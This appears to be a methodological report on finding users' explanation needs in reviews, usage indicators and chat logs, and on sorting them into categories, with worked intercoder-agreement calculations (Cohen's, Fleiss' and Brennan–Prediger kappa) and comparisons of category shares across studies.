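Language models can now do much of the sorting of reviews and posts. Obaidi and colleagues ruled them out for the navigation apps because they had too little training data, but current models can work from a written definition and a few examples. *From Online User Feedback to Requirements* (Mallya, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025) evaluated language models on classifying online feedback and turning it into specifications, but not on explanation needs specifically. A team should therefore measure how many needs its model misses. If the model rejects 4,000 posts and a person finds four needs in a random 400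 of them, the model has probably missed about 40 in total.

Writing requirements from the needs is harder. In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 write one requirement and one explanation for each of 58 reviews. The model sometimes carried over irrelevant or emotional content from the reviews, and people preferred the requirements that humans had written. Today's models are far more capable, so this result doesn't show how well they would do. But neither a model nor a person can recover details that the reviewer left out.

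### Signs in how people use the software

Users who never write about a problem may still show it in what they do. *Identifying Explanation Needs* looked for indicators, which are observable actions, events or reactions that suggest a user needs an explanation. Its 66 participants named their needs, then described what they had done and felt when each one arose. From these answers, the researchers compiled 17 indicators in user behaviour and eight in system events.

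The participants most often described interruptions to their work. They reported back-and-forth navigation, such as searching through the settings, 44 times. Other behavioural indicators include cancelling or repeating an action, restarting the program, entering a wrong password several times, and clicking rapidly on something that doesn't respond. The system events include crashes, long loading times, design changes and the first use of a function after an update. Software can record these events, so developers can find them without watching users.

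The proportion of needs with a detectable behaviour differed greatly between the five categories.

| Category | Needs | With a detectable behaviour | Most common behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 99 | 82 (83%) | Back-and-forth navigation (32) |
| System behaviour | 35 | 31 (89%) | Repeating an action or restarting (5 each) |
| Domain knowledge | 15 | 4 (27%) | Back-and-forth navigation (2) |
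| Privacy and security | 11 | 1 (9%) | Back-and-forth navigation (1) |
| User interface | 3 | 2 (67%) | Back-and-forth navigation (2) |

Someone who can't find the export function keeps looking or gives up, and both can show up in a usage log. Questions about data rarely interrupt a task, so a team that relies on usage logs may wrongly conclude that its users have few such questions.

All of these figures come from what people remembered doing. Nobody observed them, so the catalogue leaves out anything they did without noticing.

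More importantly, the researchers didn't measure how often the same behaviours occur without a need. They started with needs and asked what people had done, whereas a team using the indicators starts with a behaviour and has to guess whether there was a need. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 sessions involve an interaction need, and users navigate back and forth in 16 of those 50, which is roughly the rate in the survey. If users also do so in 10% of the other 950 sessions, perhaps to compare two products, that adds 95 false alarms, and only about one flagged session in seven involves a need. The 50 in 1,000 and the 10% are invented, but a team can't know how far to trust an indicator until someone measures the real rates.

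The indicators also need precise thresholds before software can detect them. *Identifying Explanation Needs* suggests counting five to ten clicks within a short period as click spamming, but the right number will depend on the program. For instance, a player may click that fast throughout a game without being confused.

For now, the indicators are most useful for deciding where to ask questions. A team can record people using a realistic prototype, find the moments when they go back and forth or cancel something, and then ask what they were trying to do. The team can also look for the same patterns in usage data from a released product, provided users know they are being recorded. Logging their mouse movements without telling them would raise privacy questions that also need explaining. *Identifying Explanation Needs* also proposes using indicators to trigger explanations while the program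 is running, but then every false alarm would interrupt a user.

### Pulse, facial expressions and gaze

Physical reactions might reveal needs that don't show up in a usage log. Participants in the indicator survey reported a physical reaction, such as frowning or sighing, for nine of the 15 domain knowledge needs, but a detectable behaviour for only four. They also reported negative emotions, most often annoyance, for more than 60% of all needs.

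In 2024, Deters, Droste and Schneider tried to detect explanation needs from biometric data, including the skin's electrical activity and the blood volume pulse. According to *Identifying Explanation Needs*, some results were promising, but the signals couldn't reliably identify a need. One likely difficulty is that these signals indicate emotional arousal, which has many causes. For example, a user may be angry about a price increase even though they know why the company raised the price.

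Eye tracking may be more specific because it also shows what the person was looking at. *Predicting When and What to Explain From Multimodal Eye Tracking* had people work with an agent in a virtual kitchen and found that their gaze patterns differed when they were confused. It also distinguished moments when users needed the agent's decisions explained from moments when they needed help with the task.

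The Hannover group has continued this work. The Researchr page *Jakob Droste* lists two related papers from a 2026 conference, one on identifying explanation needs from gaze and pupil measurements and one on creating needs by using faulty tutorials to cause misunderstandings. Such deliberate errors could help researchers test indicators of need, because they would know in advance where a need is likely to arise. However, even a reliable eye tracker would mostly be useful in a laboratory, because few users would agree to have a camera follow their eyes while they write e-mails.

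### What might carry over to a chat interface

Chat interfaces have fewer menus, so back-and-forth navigation is probably a less useful indicator there. Other indicators have plausible counterparts in chat. The counterparts in the table are inferred from the catalogue, which didn't examine chat interfaces separately. Each could also have a cause other than a need for explanation, which a team would have to rule out.

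| Indicator in the catalogue | Possible counterpart in a chat | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action | Rephrasing a request or regenerating the reply | The user wants several drafts to choose from |
| Cancelling an action | Stopping a reply halfway | The user has already read enough |
| Inactivity | A long pause before approving an agent's command | The user has left the desk |
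| Unusual system response | A refusal, or a different answer to the same question | The user already knows the reason |
| First use after an update | The first conversation after a change of model | The user hasn't noticed the change |

Repetition is especially ambiguous. A user who regenerates a poem three times is probably choosing between versions, but one who regenerates the answer to a tax question three times may not know which answer to believe. A team should look at the type of task before counting repetitions.

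Chat logs also contain explicit needs, since users can ask the chatbot why it did something or what it remembers about them. Searching for such questions is an easy way to start, but Krause and Vossen (2020) argue in *When to explain* that an agent that waits for direct questions will miss many situations that call for an explanation. They add indirect triggers such as confusion and uncertainty. Some users show neither, such as the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who often approve an agent's actions without looking closely.

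A team can measure the missing false-alarm rate for its own product with a small test. It could pick 40 moments that an indicator flagged and 40 random moments that it didn't, show each to the user concerned within a day, and ask what, if anything, they had wanted to know. If users name a need for 12 of the flagged moments and four of the others, the indicator points to needs, but 70% of its flags are false alarms. It would be accurate enough to help choose whom to interview, but not to decide when to interrupt users with an explanation.

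## Sorting answers into categories and checking that coders agree

Interviews, surveys, app reviews and chat logs all give a team statements in users' own words. Before the team can count the needs in them, someone has to decide which need each statement expresses, and a second person has to check that the decision doesn't depend on who made it.

### From an answer to a coded need

The studies of explanation needs differ in detail, but their procedures combine into seven steps:

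1. Split each answer into separate needs. In their taxonomy for app reviews, Obaidi and colleagues advise writing down the question that an answer would resolve. If answering it would leave a second question open, there are two needs. A user who describes the same problem three times still has one.
2. Set aside remarks that aren't needs. "Please move Settings back" is a preference, whereas "I cannot tell where Settings went after the redesign" shows that the user lacks some knowledge.
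3. Mark each need as explicit or implicit. For an implicit need, note the words that suggest the gap, so that others can check the inference.
4. Have two coders assign a category to each need, working separately from the same written guidelines.
5. Compare their labels before they discuss them, because agreement reached by talking says nothing about how clear the guidelines are.
6. Resolve the conflicts. In the use-case study by Burgath and colleagues, a third coder decided, and if that coder preferred a category neither of the others had chosen, all three talked until they agreed.
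7. Revise the guidelines wherever the same kind of conflict keeps coming up, then recode the earlier answers that the change affects.

Splitting answers into separate needs can change the totals considerably. In the corpus that Obaidi and colleagues used, 2,185 reviews contain at least one need and 3,298 needs in total, so recording only one per review would have missed about a third of them. One review contained eight. Splitting changed the count less in the use-case study, where employees wrote short notes beside single steps and the coders divided 165 notes into 173 remarks.

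It is best to settle the list of needs before anyone assigns categories. MAXQDA's *Intercoder Agreement*, a help page for a widely used coding program, explains that measures such as kappa normally require passages defined in advance. If each coder also decides which passages to mark, it is unclear how often they would agree by chance.

Obaidi and colleagues recommend that future studies first report how well coders agree on which passages contain an explanation need, and then measure agreement on the categories.

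### Measuring agreement

Suppose the company with the new AI assistant has collected its employees' answers. Two coders label ten statements, invented for this example, using the five categories and a sixth label, "no need".

| | Statement | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I undo a change it made to my calendar? | Interaction | Interaction |
| 2 | Why did it move my meeting to Friday? | System behaviour | System behaviour |
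| 3 | What does "agent mode" mean? | Domain knowledge | Domain knowledge |
| 4 | Who can read the files I upload? | Privacy and security | Privacy and security |
| 5 | I asked the same thing twice and got two different answers, which confused me. | System behaviour | System behaviour |
| 6 | Where do I find my old chats? | Interaction | Interaction |
| 7 | Please add a dark mode. | No need | No need |
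| 8 | Why does it still know about my holiday plans from last month? | System behaviour | Privacy and security |
| 9 | Since the update I can't find the attachment button. | Interaction | User interface |
| 10 | It rewrites half my e-mail without asking. Who wanted that? | No need | System behaviour |

The coders agree on seven of the ten statements, so their percentage agreement is 70%. Some of that agreement could be due to chance. Kappa measures correct for this with the formula (O − E) / (1 − E), where O is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to that expected by chance. Versions of kappa differ in how they calculate E.

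For Cohen's kappa, which compares two coders, E depends on how often each coder used each label. Coder A chose "interaction" for three statements and coder B for two. If each had assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would have chosen "interaction" for 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of statements. Adding the corresponding products for the other five labels gives E = 0.20, so Cohen's kappa is (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.625.

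Fleiss' kappa also works for three or more coders. O is then the average share of pairs of coders who agree, so a statement on which two of three coders agree counts as one third, because only one of the three pairs agrees. E is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all coders' labels. Here, "interaction" accounts for five of the 20 labels, or 0.25, which contributes 0.0625. E is 0.21, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.62.

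Brennan and Prediger's version sets E to 1/k, where k is the number of labels, regardless of how often the coders used each one. This gives (O − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), which is 0.64 for the ten statements with six labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, gives a formula for an older coefficient, Bennett's S, that looks different but is algebraically the same.

In the use-case study, the coders agreed on 76.28% of assignments. With six labels, the formula gives (0.7628 − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6), or about 0.72, which matches the kappa that Burgath and colleagues report. With five labels, the same percentage would give 0.70, so anyone who quotes this kind of kappa should also state the number of labels.

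Ten statements illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to judge the guidelines. The 95% confidence interval for seven out of ten runs from about 40% to 89%, which corresponds to a Brennan and Prediger kappa between 0.28 and 0.87. With 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%. Researchers usually call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", but as James notes, these thresholds are not universally accepted.

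The three disagreements are more useful to the team than the kappa. In statement 10, the coders disagree about whether the question is rhetorical, which they may be able to settle from the rest of the interview. For statement 9, the team needs a rule for deciding whether the user wants to find the button or to know why it moved.

Statement 8 fits two categories. The user may be asking how the assistant came to mention the holiday, which is a question about system behaviour, or what it stores about them, which is a question about privacy. If the full answer shows that the user wants to know both, the coders should split the statement into two needs. If there is only one need and both labels are equally justified, Obaidi and colleagues recommend keeping both coders' first choices, noting the alternative and the reason for it, and flagging the case if it remains unresolved. Users of a product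 with a memory feature will ask such questions often enough to justify a written rule.

The coders could also be allowed to give a statement several categories, but Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa both require exactly one. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) remove this restriction in *Measuring agreement among several raters* by treating each category as a separate yes-or-no decision and pooling the results. If coder A had ticked system behaviour and privacy for statement 8, and coder B only privacy, they would disagree about system behaviour and agree about every other category.

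### When one category dominates

In the worked example, the three kappas are almost the same because the coders used a mix of labels. They can differ widely when most items get the same label, which is normal for app reviews. In *From App Features to Explanation Needs*, two requirements engineers labeled 495 recent reviews as containing an explicit need, an implicit need or no need, and 429 contained none.

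A third coder who marked all 495 reviews "no need" without reading them would match the final label for 87% of them. Cohen's kappa would be 0, because 87% is also the agreement expected by chance from someone who always gives that answer. Brennan and Prediger's kappa would be 0.80, because it sets chance agreement at only 33% when there are three labels, so a coder who found none of the 66 needs could look reliable by that measure.

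The two engineers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. If both used the labels about as often as they appear in the final data, they must have agreed on roughly 97% of the reviews, and Brennan and Prediger's kappa would be about 0.96.

Cohen's kappa has the opposite weakness, since it can be very low even when agreement is fairly good. *Digital Tooth Colour Acquisition* compared two devices for measuring the colour of teeth. On one colour scale, the devices matched exactly for a quarter of the teeth, but Cohen's kappa was close to zero because most teeth fell within a narrow range of light shades. Brennan and Prediger's coefficient indicated slight to fair agreement for the same measurements.

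*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends switching to another measure, such as Gwet's AC1, once one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases. AC1 calculates chance agreement so that the result stays stable when one label dominates. But *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) found that when one class was much rarer than the other, AC1 stayed above 90% even if no cases of the rarer class matched. This is a serious drawback for explanation needs, where the rare label is often the one that matters.

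Agreement measures can differ widely for a rare label. In a later study, three coders used "Meta" for needs whose subject they couldn't determine. Obaidi and colleagues report pairwise agreement of 98% and an AC1 of 0.98 for this label, but a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.25. At least one coder applied the label to 81 of 3,185 passages. These passages received 102 votes for it in all, so at least 60 of them had only one coder's vote. The low kappa describes the label better, because the coders rarely agreed on when to use it. A team can avoid much of the argument over measures by also reporting how many items each coder gave a rare label and how many of these they had in common.

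### Agreement by category

An overall kappa can hide a category that the coders keep confusing with others, so Burgath and colleagues also report agreement for each category. The intervals in the table are rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from their figures.

| Category | Assignments | Agreement | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| System behaviour | 130 | 78% | 71–85% |
| Interaction | 110 | 75% | 67–83% |
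| Domain knowledge | 53 | 72% | 58–82% |
| Privacy and security | 17 | 88% | 66–97% |
| User interface | 2 | 0% | 0–66% |

The assignments add up to 312, but the employees made only 173 separate remarks. The column probably counts both coders' labels, since MAXQDA by default checks every passage that either coder marked. If so, a remark the coders agreed on counts twice, and the true intervals are wider than those in the table.

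Coders agreed most on privacy and security, which is plausible because people who worry about their data tend to mention data. But the interval for this category overlaps with the one for domain knowledge, so the study doesn't establish that privacy needs are easier to recognise.

The 0% agreement for user interface comes from two remarks that one coder put in this category and the other did not. One more remark that both coders put there would have raised the figure to 50%, so the result can't show whether the category is badly defined. Interface needs are also rare in the other studies that used the five categories, so waiting for more to turn up could take a long time. A team that cares about this category could instead collect or write 20 statements close to its boundary with interaction and have both coders label them.

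Overall agreement on the five categories has been similar across studies. In the survey that produced them, the two coders reached a Brennan and Prediger kappa of 0.77 on the main categories, according to Droste and colleagues. The coders in *Identifying Explanation Needs* applied the same guidelines to new survey answers and reached 0.68, and those in the use-case study reached 0.72. However, all the coders were familiar with explainability research, and some had helped to develop the categories. Company coders who are new to the subject will probably disagree more at first.

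### Revising the guidelines

Clearer guidelines can greatly increase agreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, coded texts from 14 political science studies without training or discussion. For one task, their agreement was about 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They then wrote clearer definitions, stated what to include and exclude, and explained how to treat mixed cases. When they coded the same texts again, agreement rose to 0.64.

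Part of the gain may come from the coders having seen the texts before. But the researchers also gave the old and new guidelines to language models, and most of the recent models came closer to the human coders with the new ones. Since the models retain nothing from earlier runs, the wording probably explains much of the improvement. Two small, older models did worse with the new guidelines, which were longer.

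Revising the coding guidelines doesn't always visibly improve agreement. Droste and colleagues reviewed their guidelines after each half of the data in the first two rounds of coding, yet kappa fell from 0.87 to 0.81 between the halves of the first round and from 0.81 to 0.74 between those of the second. The later answers may have been harder to code.

A team can also raise agreement by making its guidelines worse. If a rule said to code every doubtful statement as interaction, the largest category, the coders would agree more often but would miscode questions about data. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category can make the results less valid, and James points out that coders can agree closely while applying biased or oversimplified guidelines. It is better to keep a short list of unresolved statements and report how the totals would change if they were all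 coded the other way.

A team with only one coder can use language models as additional coders. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, which used political texts, 12 of the 13 models tested agreed with the three researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. The models disagreed with each other mainly on the texts that divided the researchers. A team could therefore have two or three current models label all its statements, then read the statements that the models labeled differently. The team should also read a random sample of the others, because the models may misunderstand a statement in the same way. The study required only a yes or no for each text, so models may find it harder to choose among five categories of need.

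### Four labels for each need

Disagreements can also be a sign that coders have to choose between labels that are both correct. If an update moves a search bar and a user asks where it went, the need is about both the update and the interface. Obaidi and colleagues began sorting app reviews with 15 top-level categories that overlapped in this way. They first tried putting time at the top of the hierarchy, but this only gave one property priority over the rest. They then gave each need four labels, one for each dimension in the table.

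| Dimension | What it records | Labels in the final version | Agreement in the first test | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time aspect | Whether the need concerns an update or future plans | Update issues, future plans, absent | 97.1% | 0.91 |
| Unexpected behaviour and bugs | Whether the app did something the user didn't expect | Performance degradation, data loss, incorrect result, absent | 77.9% | 0.61 |
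| Software feature | How the need relates to a feature | Feature request, modification, confusion, absent | 64.4% | 0.47 |
| System aspect | What the user wants to understand | Internal subjects such as login or permissions, and external ones such as hardware or business | 62.5% | 0.58 |

The question "Why was the offline mode removed after the latest update?" would be coded as an update issue and a feature modification. It does not describe unexpected behaviour in the sense of a bug. Its system aspect is development rationale, the label for questions about the reasons behind a decision.

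For the first test, two coders independently labelled 104 reviews with an earlier version of the scheme. Obaidi and colleagues had chosen the reviews to cover as many categories as possible, so rare categories appear more often than they would in a random sample. The coders agreed on 314 of 416 single labels (75.5%), but on all four labels for only 35 of the 104 reviews. If disagreements in one dimension were unrelated to disagreements in the others, multiplying the agreement rates for the four dimensions would predict full agreement on about 32 reviews, which is close to the actual 35. The disagreements were therefore spread across many reviews, and the researchers could not have solved the problem by setting aside a few confusing ones.

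In the table, the coders agreed slightly more often on the software feature than on the system aspect, but kappa is lower for the feature because it corrects for chance agreement. One coder used the feature label "unclarity" for 69 reviews and the other for 46, so they would have agreed on about a third of the feature labels by chance, compared with about a ninth of the system aspects.

The test used one excerpt per review, although 41 of the full reviews contained more than one need, so it doesn't show whether the coders would have split the reviews the same way.

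### How disagreements changed the categories

Obaidi and colleagues examined every disagreement and changed the scheme accordingly:

- In all 23 disagreements about unexpected behaviour, one coder saw a problem of this kind and the other saw none. They never confused one type of problem with another. The researchers kept the types and clarified that expected limitations of an app don't count as unexpected behaviour.
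- Among the system aspects, labels such as "content", "user experience" and "main app functionality" mixed the affected part of the app with the user's opinion of it and the app's general purpose. The new definitions refer only to the subject of the question.
- For software features, the researchers merged "unclarity", "missing" and "definition" into "feature confusion", and combined changed and removed features into "feature modification".
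- Each dimension had its own name for cases where it didn't apply. The first three now all use "absent".

Merging "unclarity" with neighbouring feature labels probably solved only a small part of the problem, because it doesn't resolve disagreements about whether a review contains a feature. In 27 of the 37 disagreements about features, one coder chose "unclarity" and the other saw no feature in the review.

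Results from a later dataset fit this explanation. Three trained coders who hadn't helped to develop the scheme applied the final version to needs from a separate set of 5,004 reviews. Their Fleiss' kappa for "feature confusion" was only 0.41. At least one coder applied that label to each of 1,351 passages, so rarity can't explain the low agreement. Agreement was high for advertisements (0.83), business (0.81) and permissions (0.80), which users tend to name outright.

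The later figures don't show whether the revision made the scheme more reliable overall. For the time aspect, where the first two coders had almost always agreed, the later coders reached a kappa of only 0.65 on whether a need mentioned an update or future plans at all. The reviews, the coders and the way of calculating agreement had all changed, and Obaidi and colleagues say that a fair comparison would require testing both versions on the same new material.

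### When one label is enough

Assigning each need to one category is enough if a team only wants to know which kinds of explanation its users lack. Each need then counts once, so the totals are easy to read, and coders can learn five definitions in an afternoon. A small project with 50 statements hardly needs categories for anything else, because the team can reread every statement.

More labels are worthwhile when people will search the same collection for different things. A support team may want every question about the latest update, while a designer wants every question about one feature. Many reviews fit more than one label. Of the 104 reviews, one coder found at least two of the three optional properties (a time reference, unexpected behaviour or a feature) in 57, and the other found at least two in 43.

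Each extra label takes time and adds another chance to disagree. If two coders agreed on 90% of the labels in each of four dimensions, and their disagreements were unrelated across dimensions, they would assign the same four labels to only about two thirds of the needs. These mismatches matter little if people search one dimension at a time, but much more if the company uses all four labels to decide which team receives a question. Nobody has yet shown that four labels lead to better decisions than one.

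A sensible compromise for the company with the AI assistant is to assign each statement one of the five categories and record the feature concerned in a separate field, such as memory, file search or calendar. Coders can usually copy the feature from the user's own words, so they should rarely disagree about it. The company can then separate privacy questions about memory from those about uploaded files, which need different explanations. To find out later which questions followed an update, it can compare the statements' dates with the release history instead of asking coders to add a third label.

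## How far the categories agree across studies

Studies can agree about the five categories in different ways. Coders may be able to apply the categories to new answers, researchers who start from scratch may arrive at much the same list, and each category may account for a similar share of needs across studies. Studies can agree in one of these ways without agreeing in the others. For example, two studies can use the same categories but find different shares of needs in each.

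A team that wants to reuse earlier work needs to distinguish the categories from the published share of needs in each one. The categories can serve as a checklist if coders can apply them and few needs fall outside them. The shares can guide the team's priorities only if they stay similar across products.

### Applying the categories to new answers

Coders can apply the categories to new answers fairly consistently, with kappas of about 0.7. Coders also assigned all 163 needs in *Identifying Explanation Needs* and all 153 in the use-case study by Burgath and colleagues to one of the five categories. This is only weak evidence that the list is complete, because coders in the second study could choose only one of those five or "no need".

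The personnel study, *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, gives a better idea of what the original five categories miss, because it added two more. Of the 364 distinct needs from the survey, 67 (18%) went into the new categories, with 58 in "feature missing" and nine in "business". Respondents saw the original five categories partway through the survey and then added another 37 needs. Nine of these concerned missing features, more than any other category gained, although missing features were not on the list.

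Obaidi and colleagues also used an extended version of the scheme in their study of navigation apps. This version has a "timing" label for past or desired changes and a "meta information" label for needs that coders can't easily assign elsewhere.

The navigation company's support staff also assigned reviews to categories after an interview introduced them to the task. Obaidi and colleagues mention that raters had difficulty agreeing. In their later taxonomy for app reviews, they also mention a 2026 journal article on the personnel program that examines how participants and analysts assigned needs to categories, a harder test than comparing two researchers.

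### How often each category comes up

The table compares four studies that counted needs in all five categories. The percentages leave out the two categories added for the personnel program, so that the columns are comparable.

| Category | 2023 survey of everyday software | 2025 indicator survey | 2026 use-case study | 2025 personnel-software survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 159 (50.5%) | 99 (60.7%) | 52 (34.0%) | 52 (17.5%) |
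| System behaviour | 95 (30.2%) | 35 (21.5%) | 67 (43.8%) | 77 (25.9%) |
| Domain knowledge | 27 (8.6%) | 15 (9.2%) | 23 (15.0%) | 102 (34.3%) |
| Privacy and security | 23 (7.3%) | 11 (6.7%) | 10 (6.5%) | 4 (1.3%) |
| User interface | 11 (3.5%) | 3 (1.8%) | 1 (0.7%) | 62 (20.9%) |
| Total in the five categories | 315 | 163 | 153 | 297 |
| Added: missing features | – | – | – | 58 |
| Added: business | – | – | – | 9 |
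| Rank correlation with the 2023 survey | – | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Needs that would have to change category to match the 2023 shares | – | 11% | 20% | 43% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. The formula is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of categories and D is the sum of the squared differences between each category's two ranks.

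In the 2023 survey, interaction ranks first, followed by system behaviour, domain knowledge, privacy and security, and user interface. In the personnel survey, the same categories rank fourth, second, first, fifth and third. The differences in rank are 3, 0, 2, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 18, so the rank correlation is 1 − 108/120 = 0.1. In the use-case study, only the top two categories swap places, so the squares add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

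Five categories can be ranked in 120 ways. If every ranking were equally likely, a correlation of 0.9 or more would occur only 4% of the time, but one of 0.1 or more would occur 47.5% of the time. The personnel survey's ranking could therefore easily be this close to the 2023 ranking by chance.

Rankings also don't show how large the differences are. The indicator survey has a correlation of 1.0 with the 2023 survey, although its share for interaction is ten percentage points higher. The last row of the table gives the percentage of a survey's needs that would have to move to another category to match the 2023 shares. It is 11% for the indicator survey and 43% for the personnel survey.

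System behaviour ranks first or second in all four studies, making it the most stable result. Privacy and security has nearly the same share in three of them, but the counts are small. Ten needs out of 153 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 12%, so the close match may be partly due to chance.

The later papers report totals only for the main categories, so they can't show whether questions about algorithms are always as rare as in the 2023 survey, where they made up 4.8% of needs.

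### What may explain the differences

The 2023 survey and the indicator survey are the most alike in design. Both asked people about three programs they had recently used, and both recruited through networking platforms and the university's notice board. Participants in the indicator survey were younger (about 31 on average, compared with 38 in 2023), and more of them were women (56%, compared with 35%). The order of the categories was the same in both surveys, which suggests that it doesn't depend heavily on age or gender.

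The indicator survey asked directly for explanation needs and gave an example from each category, whereas the 2023 survey asked what had frustrated or confused people. Either change could have raised the share of interaction needs. The ten-point gap could also be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval is about one to 20 points if every need is treated as independent, but the true interval is wider because needs from the same person tend to be alike.

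The method probably explains why system behaviour overtook interaction in the use-case study. Burgath and colleagues point out that use cases often state explicitly what the system does. The results for the two programs support this explanation. System behaviour accounted for 42% of the needs for Microsoft Teams and 45% for the grid program Envilio, and interaction for 35% and 33%. These shares are similar although the programs have little in common, and participants read about both in the same format. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, interaction made up 71% of the needs for design and engineering software, the type closest to Envilio, but that figure comes from only 14 needs.

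Differences between types of software are clearer in the smaller categories. Privacy and security made up 12.5% of the needs for Teams, close to the 13.6% for communication software in 2023, but only 4% for Envilio. Domain knowledge made up 10% for Teams and 17% for Envilio, which has a more specialised purpose. These shares are each based on four to 18 needs, so they are consistent with software type making a difference but don't prove that it does.

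In every version of the personnel study's interviews and survey, domain knowledge came first, followed by system behaviour, user interface, interaction, and privacy and security, whether or not people had seen the categories. The focus groups produced too few needs for a reliable order, but domain knowledge came first there too. So neither the choice between interviews and a survey nor when people saw the categories can explain why this study differs so much from the others.

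Seeing the categories first also made little difference to each category's share of needs. Domain knowledge accounted for 40% of needs in interviews where people saw the categories from the start, and 43% where they hadn't yet seen them. For interaction, the figures were 10% and 9%. Each group had nine people, so a moderate effect is still possible, but seeing the categories first is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between the personnel survey and the 2023 survey.

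Another possible cause is that the studies counted needs differently. The personnel study counted a need only once even if many employees named it, while the 2023 survey counted each need that coders found. The published repetition rates give totals of 161 mentions for domain knowledge, 98 for system behaviour, 77 for user interface, 59 for interaction and five for privacy and security. When repeats are counted, the order stays the same and the share of domain knowledge rises to 40%. Many employees were evidently stuck on the same terms or elements of the program, which suggests that the program accounts for part of the difference.

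The coding, done largely by one engineer, may account for another part of the difference. The boundary between interaction and user interface is especially unclear. Under the five categories, someone who can't find the settings has a navigation need, which belongs to interaction. In the newer taxonomy for app reviews, the user interface label includes "difficulties in navigating the app". The personnel study also drew on an extended coding scheme, so its coder may have placed such questions under user interface. Merging the two categories avoids this problem. Together they make up 54% of needs in the 2023 survey and 38% in the personnel survey, a much smaller gap than for interaction alone.

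The "feature missing" category makes the ranking even less certain. An employee who asks how to export a list may not know that the program has no export function, and a coder with only the five categories would probably call this an interaction need. If 11 of the 58 needs under "feature missing" had been coded as interaction, interaction would have overtaken user interface and the rank correlation would have been 0.5 instead of 0.1. If all 58 had been, it would have been 0.8. Nobody knows how many of them would fit, so a correlation based on five categories is too sensitive to coding decisions to be strong evidence.

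A team that compares its results with published category shares should check how the researchers collected the needs, what software they studied, and whether the coders used extra categories. Once the team has collected more than a few dozen needs, it should trust its own counts over the published ones.

### How the categories match other schemes

If researchers using different material arrive at similar categories, those categories probably reflect something about users, not just how one research group sorts. The table matches the five categories with the taxonomy Unterbusch and colleagues derived from app reviews, the newer scheme that gives each need four labels, and the question types in the XAI Question Bank.

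Obaidi and colleagues published an outline of how the concepts in the two older taxonomies correspond to the four labels, but so far only the paper's reviewers can see the complete mapping tables. Entries with an asterisk and the whole last column are inferred from the category definitions.

| Five categories | App-review taxonomy | Four-label scheme | XAI question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Training | Software feature, with the component concerned under system aspect | None, except how to use an output |
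| System behaviour | Errata; interaction (why the app gave an output)*; training (what an action will lead to)* | Unexpected behaviour and bugs | All types except input, output and performance |
| Domain knowledge | Interaction (what a symbol means)* | System aspect, internal | None, but some questions under "others" concern terms |
| Privacy and security | Business (what happens to personal data)* | System aspect, internal | None |
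| User interface | Dissatisfaction (why something has changed)* | System aspect, internal | None |
| No category: business decisions | Business | System aspect, external | None |
| No category: missing features | Dissatisfaction* | Software feature | None |
| No category: model performance | None* | None* | Performance |
| No category: training data | None* | None* | Input |

The schemes often place the same question in different categories. In the 2023 survey, one participant wondered whether their messages would arrive if the other person unblocked them. Among the five categories, this belongs to system behaviour because it concerns the consequences of an action. In the app-review taxonomy, it is a training need, which corresponds to "feature confusion" in the four-label scheme. In the XAI Question Bank, it would be a "what if" question.

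This example also shows where the published outline is too coarse. It links system behaviour with "unexpected behaviour and bugs", but the participant hadn't noticed anything unexpected. The same is true of someone who asks how a search algorithm works. A team that switches schemes has to go back to the original statements and classify them again, rather than just rename its categories.

Converting labels from one scheme to another can also lose information. In the app-review taxonomy, questions about how to do something, which features exist and what a feature will do are separate types of training need. Obaidi and colleagues note that all three can become "feature confusion", a label that doesn't distinguish between them. Even labels with the same name may not match. Of the 104 reviews in their first test, 23 carried only the label "business" from an earlier classification. Coders applying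 the new scheme agreed that two of these were about user accounts, three about content and two about customer support.

Droste and colleagues and Unterbusch and colleagues use the name "interaction" for different things. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021) uses it in a third way, for situations in which a system's behaviour confuses the user. In one of its scenarios, Bob turns on the dishwasher at seven in the evening and nothing happens, because he once set a rule to save electricity at peak times. Under the five categories, Bob's question about why the dishwasher didn't start would concern system behaviour.

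Anyone comparing studies should therefore ignore the names and look at the definitions or, better still, at a few examples of coded statements.

The needs in the last four rows of the table don't clearly fit any of the five categories. A patient who asks how often the skin-check app misses a melanoma wants to know about performance. A coder could stretch the "algorithm" subcategory to include this, but an explanation of how the algorithm works wouldn't tell the patient its error rate. Questions about training data are also hard to place, and they can concern either the quality of the model (did the developers include photos of dark skin?) or privacy (will they use this patient's photo for training?). A team working on an AI product should add a category for each of these subjects, or at least a label for needs that don't fit.

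The XAI question types have the opposite gap, with fine divisions between questions about a model's behaviour but almost nothing on operation, privacy or the interface. Sipos and colleagues added questions about buttons and settings to the question bank. These additions are some of the better evidence that interaction and interface needs also occur with AI products, because the researchers didn't start from the five categories.

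### How independent the evidence is

The four studies in the comparison of shares aren't independent. Jakob Droste, Hannah Deters and Kurt Schneider of Leibniz University Hannover co-wrote all four, and Martin Obaidi co-wrote three. Obaidi also led the work on the four-label scheme. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their article, the two sets of reviews it relies on and the personnel study share a first author.

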